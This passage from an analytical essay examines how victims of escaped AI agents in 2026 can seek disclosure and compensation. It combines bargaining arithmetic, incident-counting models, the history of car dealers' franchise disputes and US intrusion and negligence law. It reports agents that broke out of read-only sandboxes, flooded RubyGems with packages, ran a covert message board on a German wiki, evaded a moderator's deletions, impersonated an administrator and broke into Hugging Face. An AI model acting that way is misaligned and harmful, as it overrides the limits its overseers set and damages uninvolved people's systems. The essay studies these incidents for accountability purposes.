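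The record of 2026 fits this account. Outsiders usually learned what had happened, though sometimes very late, and the largest companies changed their tests. Only Australia got a public offer of money, which was for future defences and came after its prime minister complained to the world's press. Reputation seems to give famous firms a fair amount of incentive to prevent and disclose harm, but to give any firm very little incentive to compensate for it.

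Two firms can still settle their own losses informally when others have been hurt, as long as they do not bargain away the others' rights. A harmed firm can insist on a deadline for notifying everyone whose systems or data the agents touched, and can refuse any term that stops either side from giving the facts to officials. If a settlement requires silence but sets no such deadline, an official has good reason to ask who else the agents reached.

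## Sixth test: can the weaker side insist?

An outsider has no dealings with the responsible firm to withdraw. A small company that does business with the firm could threaten to leave, but it may need that business far more than the larger firm does. Leaving would then hurt mainly the small company, and both companies would know this before they started to negotiate.

### What each side loses from a break

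Suppose a large firm's agent has damaged a small firm's systems, and the two are negotiating a payment, *P*. If they agree, they go on doing business. If they don't, they part for good and the small firm sues. A break would cost the victim $40 million in lost ties and the large firm $5 million. (All these figures are invented. In the terms of the second test, each is δv/(1 − δ), worked out separately for the two sides.)

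Take first a suit that would bring the victim nothing after legal fees, but would cost the large firm $10 million in fees and bad publicity. If the talks fail, the victim ends up $40 million worse off and the large firm $15 million worse off, so a settlement saves them $55 million between them. Economists often assume that bargainers split such a gain evenly, which gives each side $27.5 million. The victim's gain is the payment plus the $40 million of ties it keeps, so

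**P + 40 = 27.5, and P = −12.5**

A negative payment means the victim pays the large firm $12.5 million. Few victims would do that, because they can keep the relationship by dropping the matter, so in practice the victim gets nothing.

Now suppose the suit would bring the victim $60 million and cost the large firm $80 million. If the talks fail, the victim ends up $20 million better off, because the award exceeds the lost ties, and the large firm ends up $85 million worse off. Settling now gains them $65 million between them, or $32.5 million each. But the victim gives up $20 million by settling, so

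**P − 20 = 32.5, and P = 52.5**

Both answers come from one formula. It adds what the suit would bring the victim, what the suit would cost the large firm, and what the large firm would lose from a break, then subtracts what the victim would lose from a break and halves the result. The damage is not in the formula, so a victim with $50 million of damage gets no more than one with $1 million unless a court would award it more.

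A victim can also raise the payment by becoming less dependent on the large firm. If it finds another supplier and cuts its loss from leaving to $10 million, the payment in the first case rises from −$12.5 million to $2.5 million. Even then, the large firm might not believe the threat to leave, since carrying it out would still make the victim $10 million worse off than keeping quiet. The threat of the $60 million suit is credible.

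The even split probably overstates the victim's share, because a small company paying for an emergency clean-up may need money this month, while a large firm can let the talks drag on for a year.

### Car dealers who went to Congress

Macaulay, in *Law and the Balance of Power* (1966), studied a similarly lopsided relationship between American car manufacturers and their franchised dealers. Martin's *The Judicial Treatment of the Automobile Dealer Franchise Act* (1963) records that the average dealer had about $118,000 invested in the business in the mid-1950s, well over $1 million in today's money. The manufacturer could usually end the franchise whenever it liked, so it could press dealers to take cars and parts they had not ordered.

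The dealers tried several other remedies before they got a federal statute. They sued for breach of contract, but most courts enforced the one-sided agreements as written. They also organised, but Austin's *Book Review* (1967) of Macaulay's study counts this as another failure. Some states then required manufacturers to hold a yearly licence, and refused it to any that had dropped a dealer without just cause. Manufacturers got round these laws by granting short franchises and declining to renew them.

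In 1956 Congress passed the law known as the Automobile Dealers' Day in Court Act. The Act (text on GovInfo) lets a dealer sue a manufacturer in federal court for failing to act in good faith, whatever the amount at stake, and recover damages and the cost of the suit. It defines good faith as a duty to be fair "so as to guarantee" freedom from coercion. Dealers argued that coercion was just one example of bad faith, but the courts ruled that only coercion counted.

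Manufacturers won practically every case in the first seven years, according to Martin. Chaifetz (1967), in *Trade Regulation*, found that no dealer won in an appeal court until 1966. Kotula, a Ford dealer for fourteen years, lost on appeal even though he had convinced a jury that a Ford representative threatened his franchise to make him buy a particular truck. He bought the truck and sold it at a loss. Two years later Ford ended the franchise on the same representative's recommendation.

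The appeals court still ruled for Ford. It held that Kotula had not proved that the threat caused the termination. It also required him to show that the board of senior Ford executives that reviewed the decision had acted in bad faith. Chaifetz thought a dealer was very unlikely to get such proof, which would have to come from inside the manufacturer.

The Act achieved more outside the courts. Manufacturers gave dealers new safeguards against cancellation, opened more channels for complaints and rewrote their franchise agreements. Austin judges these concessions significantly greater than anything dealers won by suing. Manufacturers most likely made them because they feared what Congress or a less friendly court might do next. In bargaining terms, the Act hardly changed what a dealer could gain by suing, but it made a dispute riskier for the manufacturer. The concessions could also work against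 dealers, since a review board like the one they could now appeal to had helped Ford defeat Kotula.

Dealers did better still in state politics. They bring in about a fifth of all state sales taxes, and *State Franchise Laws, Dealer Terminations, and the Auto Crisis* (Lafontaine and Scott Morton, 2010) treats this as a source of their influence. A Department of Justice paper notes that franchise laws in almost every state forbid manufacturers to sell cars directly, and that some analysts think these laws harm consumers. A statute can therefore protect the weaker party partly at the expense of people outside the dispute.

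When General Motors and Chrysler set out to drop about 2,200 dealerships during the financial crisis, Congress stepped in again and gave the dealers a right to arbitration. The American Arbitration Association, which ran the programme, counted 1,575 disputes. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, dealers won only 55 hearings and lost 111. The other nine-tenths of the disputes were settled or withdrawn. The threat of a hearing presumably got some of those dealers better terms, but the totals don't show how many.

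The victims of AI agents would find this route harder. The car dealers were thousands of similar businesses with the same complaint, a national association and customers in every congressional district. Agents have harmed a hosting company, a security firm, a police department and some volunteers, most of them once. These victims may not know of each other, so officials may wait a long time for them to organise.

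### Who holds the evidence

OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, so it could easily afford a long lawsuit. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, described his company to CNN as "a tiny startup with like 200 people". Novak also quotes him as saying that it doesn't necessarily have "the legal resources or the will" to go to court.

OpenAI's control of the evidence was probably a bigger advantage than its money. Hugging Face had a log of everything the agents did on its own machines, which showed how they got in and what they took, but nothing about the test they came from or the people supervising it. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, the alerts and the record of what its staff decided.

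The public learned of the warnings OpenAI had received in May and June only when OpenAI released its technical report, a month after Delangue published his requests. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) begins with OpenAI's decision to let the evaluation run. If Hugging Face had accepted a payment in July, it might not have known about the best evidence that OpenAI had been careless.

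The bargaining example shows what such evidence is worth. Suppose the victim would win $100 million in court if it could prove that the large firm had ignored warnings, and has a 60% chance of proving it. The suit is then worth $60 million to the victim before its own fees. The large firm expects to lose that $60 million plus $20 million in costs, so the payment is $52.5 million, as before. If the firm withholds the records and the chance of proof falls to 20%, the suit is worth $20 million to the victim and costs the firm $40 million, so the payment drops to $12.5 million. The victim may not get even that, because the suit is now worth less than the $40 million of ties it would lose by suing.

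A court can order a firm to hand over its records, but only after the victim has sued, and the victim needs some facts before it can sue. American firms that expect a lawsuit have a duty to keep the relevant records, so the victim can take the cheaper step of writing at once to ask the responsible firm to preserve them. The request can be polite and leave room for a settlement.

People with no logs depend entirely on the responsible firm. Of the four outside accounts that OpenAI's agents used in July, one relayed outgoing traffic and another stored data. OpenAI promised to notify the services, so an account holder would learn of the activity only if OpenAI found it and told the service, and the service then told the account holder.

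### Blocked from reading its own logs

A log is of little use to a victim who cannot read it in time. Hugging Face's attacker had left more than 17,000 recorded actions, some of them decoys, and the company wanted AI agents to sort through them. It first sent the logs to leading commercial models through their developers' online services. The developers' safety filters rejected the logs because they were full of real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face, the filters could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker".

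Hugging Face did not name the models. Fortune (2026) reported only that a leading American AI company had made the model that failed. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, the company whose filters hindered the analysis had no stake in the dispute. But a victim might equally ask the responsible firm's own model to analyse the damage, and that firm sets the model's filters.

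Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so no outside company could refuse the request. Hugging Face used the model to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The logs also stayed on the company's own machines, which mattered because they referred to stolen credentials.

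OpenAI's agents had meanwhile been attacking without their usual filters. Hugging Face saw the imbalance and advised other defenders to choose a capable model and have it running on their own hardware before an attack. It did not conclude that commercial models should have fewer safeguards. The advice is good for a company with spare hardware and specialists, but readers who commented on the post disagreed about whether a small firm could afford to follow it.

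*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that an American ban on Chinese models would have removed this option. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors, but wants policymakers to test how well American models serve defenders in practice before assuming they are enough.

Two other remedies would let defenders keep using commercial models. One is the access programme that OpenAI opened to Hugging Face after the intrusion. But a firm needs OpenAI's approval before it is attacked, and a small firm may first hear of the programme during an emergency.

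OpenMined, a non-profit that develops tools for controlling how AI systems use data, proposes an alternative in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. A defender would send the developer proof of who it is, where the logs came from and why it wants them analysed, and the developer could then make a narrow exception for that request. This would be quicker than vetting a whole company, but the proof would have to remain trustworthy after an intrusion. OpenAI's agents had collected Hugging Face's credentials, and an intruder with the right ones might pass as the victim's security team.

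Both remedies also leave the decision with the developer. A place in an access programme is valuable, but the developer can withdraw it, so the victim has more to lose by breaking with the developer. If Hugging Face came to rely on OpenAI's models for its defence, it would be in a weaker position the next time OpenAI's agents got loose. A harmed firm that accepts access as a remedy should ask for a fixed term that the developer cannot cut short over a dispute.

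### Sympathy and a platform

A smaller, poorer firm may not be the weaker side. It can have public support, and it can run something the larger firm needs. Hugging Face had both advantages. It had done nothing wrong, journalists wanted to talk to Delangue, and OpenAI uses data that Hugging Face hosts. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site.

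Sympathy made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent and probably helped to bring out the technical report, but it had not brought the $100 million of computing power by the end of August. This may be partly because Delangue gave away some of his leverage. When CNN asked whether Hugging Face would sue if OpenAI did not commit the computing power, he replied, "We don't want to." That answer moved his company towards the first case in the bargaining example, where a suit brings nothing.

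He did leave one threat open in the same interview by reminding viewers that the attack was a crime. Hugging Face would not have to pay for a prosecution, but it also could not start or stop one, so it could hardly use the threat to get a payment.

The platform gave Hugging Face less leverage over OpenAI than it might seem. Developers and companies trust Hugging Face with their work because it serves everyone, including rival firms. If it shut OpenAI out over a quarrel, every other large user would wonder whether it might be next. Huang, who runs Nvidia, promised that the site would stay open to "every model builder" under its new owner, which makes a threat to exclude OpenAI even less credible.

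Huang announced on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The price casts some doubt on the description of Hugging Face as a tiny startup. A company worth that much could have found the money for lawyers in July, so it was probably reluctant to sue more because it didn't want to than because it couldn't afford to. The $100 million it wanted was less than 1% of the sale price.

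If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, the company would have a parent that OpenAI cannot easily ignore, because OpenAI needs Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI is also one of Nvidia's most important customers, and Nvidia may not want to risk those sales over a subsidiary's clean-up bill. Nvidia might therefore be less eager than Delangue to press the request he made on behalf of the developers who use the site.

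Hugging Face therefore passes this test for disclosure but not for compensation. It could embarrass OpenAI into explaining itself, but it had no threat believable and damaging enough to make OpenAI pay.

### Volunteer maintainers

Much of the software that AI firms use comes from open-source projects that volunteers maintain in their spare time. By August 2026, agents had bothered at least two of these volunteers, through the personal attack in February and the fake personas in the British government's tests.

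A volunteer typically loses time. Thirty hours of checking code and answering fake users, at $100 an hour, comes to $3,000. No lawyer would take the case for less than that, so the volunteer would gain nothing by suing. The volunteer also has no revenue to fall back on and no security team to keep logs. News coverage might help, and the personal attack did attract some, but reporters are unlikely to cover the tenth such case.

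Maintainers lack a platform of their own, even though large firms build on their code, because an open-source licence lets anyone keep using the code whatever its author wants. In 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu lost a dispute with the messaging company Kik over the name of a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, and withdrew all his packages in protest. One of them, *left-pad*, was only eleven lines long, but thousands of other projects depended on it and could no longer be built. npm restored it about two hours later without his consent.

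Koçulu did a great deal of damage for two hours, mostly to people who had no part in the quarrel, and he did not get the name back. A maintainer who tried the same against an AI firm would probably do no better. An organisation that acts for many projects would have a better chance. It could combine small claims into one worth a lawyer's time, keep the logs that volunteers don't keep, and ask AI firms to agree a standard payment for wasted hours. Until an organisation does this, an official who hears that a firm has "resolved" an incident with a volunteer should ask the volunteer whether it has.

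## Seventh test: is it the first time?

A volunteer who spends an evening cleaning up after someone's agent will probably let it go once. If it happens again a month later, they will be angrier, even though the second cleanup takes no longer than the first. People who settle harms informally tend to treat a first accident as bad luck and a later one as evidence about whoever caused it. They need to know how many incidents came before to judge an agent's harm this way, and in 2026 that was surprisingly hard to find out.

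### Why groups forgive a first accident

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had long managed themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the lasting ones typically start with a light penalty and raise it for serious or repeated offences. According to the anthropologist James Acheson, Maine lobstermen might warn an intruder by tying a couple of knots round his buoy, and destroy his traps if he kept coming. The diamond dealers' arbitrators were likewise lenient with the first seller of a secretly treated stone.

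Leniency makes sense because outsiders can learn little about a firm from one accident. Even a careful firm has one occasionally, and partners who drop it lose a good partner and remove its reason to repair the harm. The first firm to have a new kind of accident may also not have foreseen it, but it loses that excuse once it learns what its agents can do. The old English rule about animals that attack people likewise depended on what the owner knew.

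Forgiving a firm for a first accident means continuing to deal with it, but the firm still has to pay for the harm. Shasta County's ranchers overlooked small losses of grass, but their norm did not excuse a livestock owner from paying for a ruined crop because it was his first offence. The norm therefore doesn't support an AI firm that asks the victim of its first accident to bear the cost.

### How many accidents to overlook

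Suppose partners cannot see how carefully a firm runs its agents and can only count its incidents. A careful firm averages 0.5 incidents a year and a careless one averages 3 (both rates are invented). Each partner cuts ties with any firm that has two or more incidents in a year.

If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that this rule catches a firm. Call the average rate λ (lambda). Divide the year into *n* slices, each so short that it holds at most one incident, with a chance of λ/n. The chance of no incidents all year is (1 − λ/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ) as the slices get shorter, where e is about 2.718. A single incident could fall in any of the n slices, so the chance of exactly one is n × (λ/n) × (1 − λ/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which approaches λe^(−λ). In all other years there are at least two, so

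**P(two or more) = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ)**

This is 9% for the careful firm (1 − 0.607 × 1.5) and 80% for the careless firm (1 − 0.0498 × 4), so the rule works rather well.

Now suppose that partners have only a 50% chance of learning about each incident. The incidents they learn about still follow a Poisson distribution, but at half the rate, 0.25 for the careful firm and 1.5 for the careless one. The rule then catches the careful firm 3% of the time (1 − 0.779 × 1.25) and the careless firm only 44% of the time (1 − 0.223 × 2.5).

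| Partners cut ties at the | Careless firm, all incidents known | Careful firm, all known | Careless firm, half known | Careful firm, half known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First incident | 95% | 39% | 78% | 22% |
| Second | 80% | 9% | 44% | 3% |
| Third | 58% | 1% | 19% | Under 1% |

The first row shows why it helps to forgive a first incident. Partners who never forgive would drop the careful firm in about two years out of five. If half the incidents stay hidden, partners who punish the first incident they hear about can catch nearly as many careless firms as before, but they will punish more than twice as many careful ones.

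In practice, firms do not hide incidents at random. A careless firm that hides five in six of its incidents can have a visible rate of 0.5, the same as a careful firm that reports everything. Partners who only count visible incidents would treat the two firms alike, and a firm that noticed this would have a reason to stop reporting. Partners should therefore give more weight to an incident that someone else had to discover than to one the firm reported itself.

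Real counts have two other problems. A firm that runs six times as many agents as the careful firm, with the same care, will also average 3 incidents a year, and outsiders rarely know how many agents a firm runs. Incidents also may not be independent. One badly designed task can send agents to a dozen websites in a week, and a partner who counts twelve accidents has learned about only one mistake. Both problems apply to OpenAI's record in 2026.

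### Two thousand packages in two days

RubyGems is the public registry where Ruby programmers download shared code. On 12 May 2026, its team closed sign-ups because hundreds of junk packages were pouring in. A member of its security team called this a "major malicious attack". Sign-ups stayed closed for four days, and the team removed more than 500 packages. Security companies were puzzled because the attacker seemed to have gone to great trouble to collect documents from British local councils that were already public.

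Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the attack to a large group of OpenAI's agents. By their count, the agents submitted a first package on 5 May, more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May, and another 83 on 18 June. The agents also ran their own code on RubyDoc.info, which builds documentation for Ruby packages, and tried to steal users' keys through a flaw in RubyGems' server that was new at the time. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the agents got any keys.

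Hundreds of the agents' packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen gave it as the author. This is weak evidence by itself, since anyone wanting to embarrass OpenAI could have done the same. The files the agents sought are better evidence. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes researchers who found that the June packages sought 49 of the same files as agents on a German wiki, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that those agents were its own. The May packages sought different files of a similar kind and used the same methods to fetch them. The evidence is a little weaker for May, when the agents did most of the damage, but it still looks convincing.

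Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI described the tasks as benign. That is probably true, and it supports the view that nobody ordered the attack, but it did not compensate RubyGems' volunteers and users for four days of disruption. OpenAI was still investigating the report on 15 September, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*.

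The researchers reported that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations and calls both bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its logs after two similar incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell the victim. The first may be more worrying for a partner trying to count incidents, because even an honest firm cannot report those it cannot find.

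### A message board on a German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers, about 25 years old and nearly abandoned. People had edited it about twenty times in the past decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on this site.

The agents had been working through timed sets of questions that they had to answer by looking things up online. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to write to it and used the wiki to exchange answers and ways around their sandbox's restrictions.

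*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that a human moderator noticed the agents' activity on 2 June and cleaned up. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. When one of them noticed that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup whose name began with ZZZ, so that the deletions would reach it last. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), citing the researchers' report, says that agents also posed as the wiki's administrator by using an almost identical username.

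Outsiders could reconstruct the episode because most of the agents' posts were still public. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to the site's logs, internet addresses connected with the company first visited on 21 June. The next day the agents abruptly stopped, apart from a brief return at the start of July. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI's staff had found the message board and probably shut the agents down. That was more than two weeks before other agents broke into Hugging Face.

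OpenAI's reports of 26 August on the Hugging Face intrusion do not explicitly mention the wiki. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company did not acknowledge the agents as its own until September, after the researchers had published. Neither the researchers' timeline nor Willison's records any message from OpenAI to the moderator who had been deleting the agents' pages.

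The damage to the dormant wiki was small, but OpenAI's silence about it did more harm. When Delangue published his requests on 25 July, he based them on an unprecedented event. If Von Arx and colleagues are right, OpenAI had by then known for a month that its agents had taken over someone else's website. The researchers think the wiki agents were probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and nobody had given the wiki agents a hacking task, so the July intrusion may still have been the first of its kind. But OpenAI's agents had got out and interfered with other people's property before, and Delangue could have used that fact in his negotiations.

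Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, responded with a warning, much as a Maine lobsterman might. He wrote on 6 September that he was "issuing a final warning" and that OpenAI should now reveal anything else it was holding back. Kitts and colleagues published their findings on RubyGems five days later. It is unclear whether OpenAI had known about that attack. Even if it had, Mowshowitz writes a newsletter and has no sanction comparable to destroying a lobsterman's traps. He had concluded in the same post that firms should not be free to decide what they disclose.

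### Government websites

On 25 September OpenAI announced that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and with data from the Census Bureau. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials and no access to private information there. In the SEC case, agents copied public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which nobody had asked for.

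Transluce announced a more serious case on the same day. Its report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, including a crude and unsuccessful attempt to get past the site's filters. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all of those matched a single question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four southern states, taken from a public test of web research. The Department said it had seen no effect on its services. OpenAI had not confirmed by the next day that the agents were its.

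Cable and colleagues also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, apparently from agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests probed for weaknesses. The tactics and timing resemble those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce says it does not "confidently attribute" these attempts to OpenAI. Canada saw no sign of a compromise, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026). A fair count should list this case separately, since the agents may belong to another firm.

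| Whose systems | When the agents were active | When the public heard of OpenAI's suspected or admitted role | Who revealed it | Days from first activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 5 May to 18 June | 11 September | Kitts and colleagues | 129 |
| DseWiki | 24 May to 2 July | 4 September | Von Arx and colleagues | 103 |
| Library and Archives Canada (attribution uncertain) | 28 May and 9 June | 30 September | Transluce | 125 |
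| US Department of Education (unconfirmed by OpenAI on 26 September) | 17 June | 25 September | Transluce | 100 |
| Australian Medicare statistics | 18 June | 23 September | Australia's prime minister | 97 |
| SEC and Census Bureau | Summer | 25 September | OpenAI | Not known |
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 21 July | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had announced the attack | 12 |

Hugging Face is the only case in which the public learned within three months whose agents were involved. RubyGems had announced the attack on it just as promptly, but nobody publicly connected the packages with OpenAI for four months, even though many had "oai" in their names.

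### OpenAI's review and its pauses

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the company's review of how its agents had used the internet "extensive and ongoing". A spokesperson said that OpenAI was notifying organisations whenever it found a possible effect on their systems. OpenAI warned the federal agencies in September even though its agents had apparently taken nothing private. This was a clear improvement on how it had handled the wiki, although Transluce was by then investigating the same activity and had given OpenAI some of its evidence.

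The company also paused training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes how it paused its most advanced training after the Hugging Face intrusion and moved resources into safety. It announced another pause within a day of disclosing the government cases. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. Around the same time, it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

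Early coverage linked the September pause to the government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different cause, which is more troubling when counting repeat incidents. That month a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after an eleven-day pause. The pause would therefore have begun several days before OpenAI announced it. Reuters reported that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, with tighter security and no internet access.

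OpenAI's eleven-day stop was short, but it must have been expensive, and the company responded far better than in June, when staff let a run continue after an alert. Still, a model had got out again about two months after the industry's most notorious escape, while OpenAI was paying close attention to its sandboxes. Partners therefore can't excuse this escape as unforeseeable, but they could reasonably forgive it because the access was limited and OpenAI stopped.

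### Do other firms have the same problem?

A firm in OpenAI's position can reply that other developers face the same problem, and the record partly supports this. Anthropic, Google and the British government's AI Security Institute have all reported agents interfering with other people's systems during tests. According to ABC News, Anthropic has also disclosed that a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. A volunteer's post listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes models from three other developers (the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families) trying to bypass a website's registration and bot checks during benchmark runs, but does not establish that any of them succeeded.

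If the whole industry averages several incidents a year, two incidents at OpenAI reveal little about OpenAI in particular. Partners who left it might move to a firm that was no safer. To that extent, the reply is good.

OpenAI's count may also look worse than its competitors' partly because its agents were easier to find. Researchers could search public archives for the "oai" label and for methods they already knew from the wiki. Another firm's agents may have left thousands of requests in the same archives without a label identifying the firm. However, no one has shown another firm's agents acting on the scale of the 2,000 packages at RubyGems or the 700 agents at Hugging Face.

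Other firms' accidents might explain why OpenAI's staff did not expect agents to take over a wiki in May, but they do not excuse OpenAI for telling nobody for over two months after apparently finding the message board. The problem being common does not reduce the harm to RubyGems, and it makes informal norms less likely to work, because when every member of a group causes the same harm, each has a reason to be lenient with the others.

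The firms differ more clearly in how their incidents came to light than in how many they had. Anthropic found its intrusions by searching its own records, although it missed one at first. In five of the seven cases in the table, a victim or an outside researcher told the public about OpenAI's suspected or admitted role before OpenAI did.

### Worse conduct or better searching

Nearly all the incidents in the table took place between May and mid-July, though the news in September could easily have given the impression that OpenAI's agents were getting out of hand that month. People were finding old incidents, and they found them quickly once they looked. Investigators at Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, spent 48 hours over one weekend examining public data. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they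 identified 55 websites that OpenAI's agents had targeted between March and September. Most of the data the agents targeted was public, but they also reached some staging sites, which organisations use to test changes before publishing them.

Better searching therefore explains most of the September news, but the agents' conduct probably also got worse in the first half of 2026, before the public knew about it. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), Cable and colleagues trace similar activity back to 6 March and, with less confidence, to November 2025. The earliest agents seem to have used an outside web service only to look things up. By March they were using it to get round limits on their access, and in May and June they tried to hack three providers of public data when ordinary methods failed. The researchers think this pattern is consistent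 with agents learning the behaviour during training, though it does not prove that they did.

It is harder to say whether conduct has improved since. The table contains nothing after July, but the five slowest cases took 97 to 129 days to surface, so people might not hear about an October incident until the new year. Cable and colleagues also saw activity of the same kind as late as 16 September. Some evidence will never turn up. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that the agents' methods left certain records erased or out of reach, and they could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data.

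The number of separate mistakes is uncertain too. The wiki, the June packages at RubyGems and several of the government cases involved similar research tasks and methods, and some of the same files. They may all come from one flaw in how OpenAI set up and rewarded those tasks. It would then be unfair to count them as five offences, but it would also be unfair to treat the whole summer as a single accident, because OpenAI had chances to correct the flaw. Under a better rule, an escape is a new offence if the firm knew of an earlier one, or would have known if it had checked its records with reasonable care. By that rule, the Hugging Face intrusion was a repeat. Without the second condition, a firm could keep its count low by never checking its records.

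Before it forgives anything, a harmed firm can ask the responsible firm for a dated list of earlier occasions on which its agents reached outside systems without permission. It can also ask when the firm last searched for such incidents and how far back it looked. The settlement can let the harmed firm reopen its claim if somebody later finds an incident the responsible firm knew about and left out. An honest firm gives up little by accepting this term. If the responsible firm reports no earlier incidents but has never searched for them, the harmed firm should not count this one as the first.

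## When to hand the matter to courts and regulators

RubyGems had no obvious leverage over OpenAI, and Hugging Face had asked for computing power but received none by the end of August. Both could turn to the law, but American lawmakers wrote the statutes on computer intrusion with human intruders in mind, and those statutes are rather poorly suited to an agent that escapes from a test.

### What a victim can claim

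The first law to consider is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against breaking into computers. It is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue for damages and a court order. Its definition of loss suits a company like Hugging Face because it includes the cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems. In most cases the victim must have lost at least $5,000 within a year and must sue within two years. A volunteer maintainer who lost $3,000 worth of time would not meet the $5,000 minimum.

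Intent is the bigger obstacle. The offences that fit an intrusion like July's require someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. For KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a reporter asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, about a foreign state deliberately doing what OpenAI's agents did. He thought it would probably be a crime under the Act. Nobody at OpenAI, however, seems to have meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. The agents chose to, but the Act cannot bind an agent, which is not a person, and courts have not settled whether a company intends whatever its software decides to do.

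Schneier's comparison with the Morris worm helps a victim less than it seems to. A federal appeals court upheld the student's conviction in 1991 even though he had not meant to cause damage, because prosecutors only had to prove that he intended the access. But he had deliberately sent his program into other people's computers, while OpenAI's staff were trying to contain their agents.

A victim could reply that OpenAI chose not to know, since American courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is very probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. OpenAI left a monitoring system switched off and restarted its tests two days after finding agents in control of a server. But its responders had also closed the escape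 routes they knew about, so its conduct looks more like carelessness than deliberate avoidance. Carelessness is not enough under the Act, which also rules out suits over the negligent design of software.

Negligence, a claim that judges developed case by case, does not require intent. The victim must show that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that courts compensate that kind of loss.

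The best-known account of reasonable care comes from *Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. An owner who skips a precaution is careless if

**B < P × L**

Suppose that running a monitor costs $1 million and reduces the chance of an escape by ten percentage points, and that an escape would cost its victim $30 million. The monitor prevents $3 million of expected harm, so a firm that leaves it off is negligent. The negligence test counts the victim's loss in full, whoever the victim is. Under an informal norm, a firm instead weighs what it would lose by angering the victim, which is close to nothing if the victim is a stranger.

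A victim who sued OpenAI could cite the company's own record, including the June alert, the restarted tests and the monitor it already owned. OpenAI could answer, as it has told the press, that other developers have the same trouble. Judge Learned Hand rejected that kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugs without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Although few tugs carried radios at the time, Hand held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

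The type of loss is a harder problem. Courts often refuse compensation when a careless act costs people money without injuring them or damaging their property. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled against businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, since the gas had not damaged anything they owned. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that a machine is damaged if the company can no longer trust it. That seems a fair argument for servers it had to rebuild, but a weaker one for its staff's lost time.

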